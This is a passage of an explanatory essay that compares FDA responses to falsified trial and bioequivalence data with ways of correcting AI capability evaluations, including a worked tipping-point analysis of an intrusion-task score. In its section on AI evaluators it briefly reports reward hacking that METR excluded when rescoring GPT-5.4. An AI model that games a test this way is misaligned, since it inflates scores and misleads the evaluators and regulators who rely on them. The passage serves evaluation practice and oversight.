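Excluding sites couldn't settle FDA's other concern, that the companies couldn't show patients had received their assigned drug. To keep the trial blind, each patient took one real drug and a placebo version of the other. After a mix-up, a patient might have taken both real drugs and risked bleeding, or two placebos and risked a stroke. One FDA official wrote that if the agency had known about the errors beforehand, "we would have refused to file it." FDA sent a complete response letter, and three months later the companies submitted analyses showing that errors were rare. FDA approved apixaban on 28 December 2012, nine months after the original deadline.

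An AI evaluator can exclude data in the same way, by grader, server or software version, but loses more precision by doing so because most AI tests are small. Suppose a careless contractor graded 20 of the 100 intrusion tasks, including 2 of the 12 successes. Excluding those tasks leaves 10 successes in 80, and the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval rises from 19.8% to 21.5%. It would be better to have someone else regrade the 20 transcripts. ARISTOTLE's researchers could not do the equivalent, because nobody could observe the patients a second time.

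### Synapse: rejecting everything from a contractor

A company usually has to show that its generic drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name version before selling it, meaning that a similar amount of the drug reaches the blood at a similar rate. In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take each version on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over several hours. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two versions' blood measurements normally has to lie between 80% and 125%.

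Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune, India, ran such studies for many drug companies. Spanish regulators inspected it, found irregularities in its data, and asked EMA for a review in July 2023. FDA examined Synapse's American studies and wrote to the company on 12 February 2024 about problems in five of them.

In several studies, different volunteers had nearly identical drug levels hour after hour. FDA described one pair whose levels were within 20% of each other at 13 of 15 usable time points, with peaks and dips in the same places. In the same study, Synapse had replaced valid measurements with repeat ones, which turned a failure into a pass. Another study measured iron in the blood of four groups of volunteers. The ratio of generic to brand was 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22 in the first three groups. Together, those groups failed the test, with an upper limit of about 134%. The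 fourth group's ratio was 0.83, and the study passed once Synapse included it.

Synapse replied with a reanalysis like the one that had worked for ARISTOTLE. It dropped volunteers with matching profiles from the calculations and reported that the studies still passed. FDA called this unacceptable because Synapse hadn't explained how the matches arose. FDA had known who altered records in ARISTOTLE and where they had worked, but nobody could say who had interfered with the data at Synapse, so removing the obvious copies didn't show that the remaining data were reliable.

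Synapse also pointed out that regulators, including FDA, had inspected it several times without detecting the false data, and that its customers' audits had reported no critical problems. FDA replied that this didn't explain why Synapse had missed the anomalies itself. FDA's reply is fair, but the earlier inspections also show that a clean record is weak evidence of sound data when nobody compares the data across volunteers.

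On 18 June 2024, FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) announced that FDA would reject all of Synapse's studies. Companies had 30 days to say whether they would repeat the essential ones elsewhere or, for generics, ask FDA to withdraw the approval. In the meantime, FDA changed the affected generics' rating to "BX", which means the evidence is insufficient to call them equivalent to the brand-name drug. Doctors can still prescribe a BX drug, but FDA doesn't recommend that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name drug.

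FDA later counted 39 affected applications, 35 of them for generics, according to Yasinski's *INVESTIGATING GENERICS*. That total is far below the "hundreds" of American drugs in her headline, even though it includes applications FDA hadn't yet approved. Europe had many more affected medicines. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that the agency reviewed over 400, found enough other evidence for about 35, and recommended suspending existing approvals or refusing new ones for the rest. The European Commission made the recommendation binding on 24 May 2024, according to EMA's *Synapse*. National authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

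Neither agency found evidence that the drugs had harmed anyone. This is weak reassurance, since a doctor would struggle to notice that a generic delivers 15% less of a drug than it should. But suddenly withdrawing a drug can leave patients without treatment, so FDA's middle status seems reasonable for most of these drugs.

The weakness of this approach is that FDA can't legally disclose which products relied on Synapse, because a company's choice of contractor is confidential. Patients can look up the BX code, but many drugs have it for unrelated reasons. Yasinski found about 187 listings for atorvastatin, a common cholesterol drug. Eight were rated BX, but the code alone doesn't show whether Synapse tested any of them.

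#### Other contractors

In a similar case, FDA inspectors found in the autumn of 2015 that staff at Semler Research in Bangalore had substituted some volunteers' blood samples for others'. FDA told Semler that a spreadsheet on the company's own server recorded the swaps. In April 2016, FDA told drug companies to repeat Semler's studies (*Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*). After FDA found similar violations at Panexcell and Synchron, two unrelated Indian firms, between 100 and 200 generic applications lost their equivalence rating, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

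FDA rejected all the data from the device laboratories that had copied animal results, but it doesn't always reject everything. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies* describes a case involving another contractor, Raptim, in which FDA's requirements depended on the type of study. Companies had to repeat essential laboratory studies, but for studies in people they could try to justify the existing data, reanalyze the samples or run a new study.

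### What happened to the published papers

FDA's decisions often don't reach the doctors who read about a trial in a journal. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false data in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 papers from these trials mentioned what the inspectors had found, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged it.

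He had to work from heavily redacted documents, so his 57 trials aren't a random sample and can't show how common misconduct is. They are better evidence about disclosure, because FDA had already found the problem in every case.

ARISTOTLE was one of Seife's examples. The falsified data went into seven papers on apixaban, according to The Rheumatologist, a specialist magazine. Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb replied that the problem was limited to one site and hadn't affected the results. FDA's reanalysis largely supports their claim about the results. But readers of the papers couldn't have known that the data needed reanalysis, and four years later Seife still knew of no journal that had warned them.

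Silence about a problem can also lead people to overreact when they find out. In 2019, two statisticians wrote to The BMJ urging caution about any conclusion that relied heavily on ARISTOTLE, citing a study of how meta-analyses changed without the trial. They disclosed fees related to this work from Daiichi Sankyo, which sells a competing drug. Removing the whole trial would discard data from more than 17,000 patients outside China because of a problem that began with 35 patients. A short notice in the original journal, with FDA's four analyses, would have addressed most of the concern.

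### How AI evaluators correct mistakes

Corrections to AI evaluations are mostly voluntary. The simplest is rescoring before publication, as when METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after excluding reward hacking. After publication, an evaluator can issue a notice and a new result. LMArena did this in April 2025, when it explained the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick and added the version Meta had actually released.

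Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to be a standard risk, and its examples include wrong answer keys, missing files and scoring rules that require details not given in the task. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that many of the tasks its models failed were scored in a way that would reject correct solutions, and that some of the answers had been in models' training data.

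Dropping a test prevents new errors but leaves the old scores in every report that cited them. METR handled this better when it changed its tasks, because it retested models and gave readers replacement figures.

A correction notice should give the old and new scores, explain the mistake and state whether it changes the conclusion. The evaluator should leave the original report online with a link to the notice, much as an audit trail keeps the original value after a nurse corrects it. The evaluator should also send the notice directly to the developer, and to any regulator or customer known to have relied on the result. Seife's study suggests that these readers may not otherwise hear about the correction.

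### What AI regulators can't do yet

| FDA's option | Nearest equivalent for AI | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a correction | The evaluator corrects its report voluntarily | A duty to report serious errors by a deadline |
| Exclude data and reanalyze | The evaluator regrades or reruns attempts | A regulator's right to see the transcripts and order a reanalysis |
| Require a new study | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself | In the United States, power to order a new test and limit the model's use meanwhile |
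| Disqualify an investigator | None | Power to bar a named person from work that supports a release, after notice and a hearing |
| Distrust everything from a firm | None, so each reader decides | Power to set aside all of an evaluator's or developer's reports until outside reviewers have checked them |

Illinois comes closest to making a specific person accountable. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under SB 315 the lead auditor must sign the annual audit, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so someone could check it if doubts arose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But fining a developer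 doesn't stop a bad auditor from taking another job, and the audit covers compliance with the law rather than the model's abilities.

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency about a matter it is handling, so an evaluator that sent invented results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could face prosecution. The law usually wouldn't apply to an evaluator that only published a false report or gave one to a developer, and it doesn't cover errors made through incompetence.

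Power over evaluators would achieve little by itself. When FDA rejects a study, the company loses something it needs, such as an approval or an equivalence rating. If an American regulator rejected an AI evaluation today, the developer could usually keep selling the model. Congress would have to attach a consequence, which could be moderate, like the BX rating. A model whose evaluation failed the checks could stay on the market, but the developer would have to stop citing the result and apply the safeguards required for a model that had crossed the threshold. A satisfactory new test would lift these conditions.

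Disqualification should remain limited to deliberate or repeated violations, as it is for investigators. An evaluator that could be disqualified over one honest scoring error would have a strong reason to hide the error. A regulator should also publish the names of the affected models, which FDA can't do for drugs tested by Synapse.

### Finishing the 12-in-100 report

Statisticians use a tipping-point analysis to find out how wrong the data would have to be before a conclusion is reversed. They change doubtful results one at a time until that happens, then judge whether that many errors are plausible.

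In the running example, 12 successes in 100 intrusion tasks put the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval at 19.8%, just below the 20% threshold. The table shows how that upper end moves if reviewers change some of the scores.

| | No successes disqualified | 1 success disqualified | 2 successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures rescored as successes | 19.8% | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| 1 failure rescored as a success | **21.0%** | 19.8% | 18.6% |
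| 2 failures rescored as successes | **22.1%** | **21.0%** | 19.8% |

The tipping point is one transcript, because if a single failure was really a success, the evaluator can no longer claim that the true rate is below 20%. Discarding one failed task as impossible would also rule out the claim, since 12 successes in 99 tasks put the upper end of the interval at 20.001%. The best estimate is much less sensitive, since reviewers would have to rescore eight failures as successes before the observed rate reached 20%.

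The ARISTOTLE trial had a result this fragile. Patients on apixaban were less likely to die than those on warfarin, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 limit. FDA's statistician calculated that one fewer death in the warfarin group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. According to CardioExchange, FDA let the companies describe the finding elsewhere on the label but kept it out of the indications statement, which lists the drug's approved uses. An AI evaluator can similarly publish a fragile result without letting a model's release depend on it.

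Suppose two people read all 100 transcripts and disagree only about attempt 41. The model broke into the target and displayed the flag, but its token budget ran out before it submitted the text. The test plan counts only submitted flags, so the official score should stay at 12. Changing the rule after seeing the results would let evaluators choose the answer they prefer. But the developer wants to know whether the model can break into networks, and in attempt 41 it did. The reviewer could write:

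> The model completed 12 of 100 tasks under the planned scoring rule (95% interval 7.0% to 19.8%). In attempt 41, it reached the flag but ran out of tokens before submitting it. Counting that attempt gives 13 of 100 (7.8% to 21.0%). The conclusion that the model's success rate is below 20% therefore depends on how one transcript is scored, and we do not consider it established. The developer and any regulator can see both readers' notes on attempt 41.

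This gives the developer much more information than "below threshold" would, without claiming that the model exceeds 20%. The reviewer should put it on the first page, because a hurried reader may stop at the score.

The evaluator can then run more tasks. If the model completed 12 of another 100, the total would be 24 in 200, the upper end of the interval would fall to 17.2%, and reversing the conclusion would take five rescored failures. The evaluator should fix the size of the second batch beforehand and report the combined result whatever it is. Since the model gets a second chance to pass, a 97.5% interval would be more cautious, and its upper end would still be 18.1%.

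The developer should add the stronger safeguards while it waits for those results, and it can remove them if the model passes. If it plans to publish the weights, it should not do so until the results arrive.
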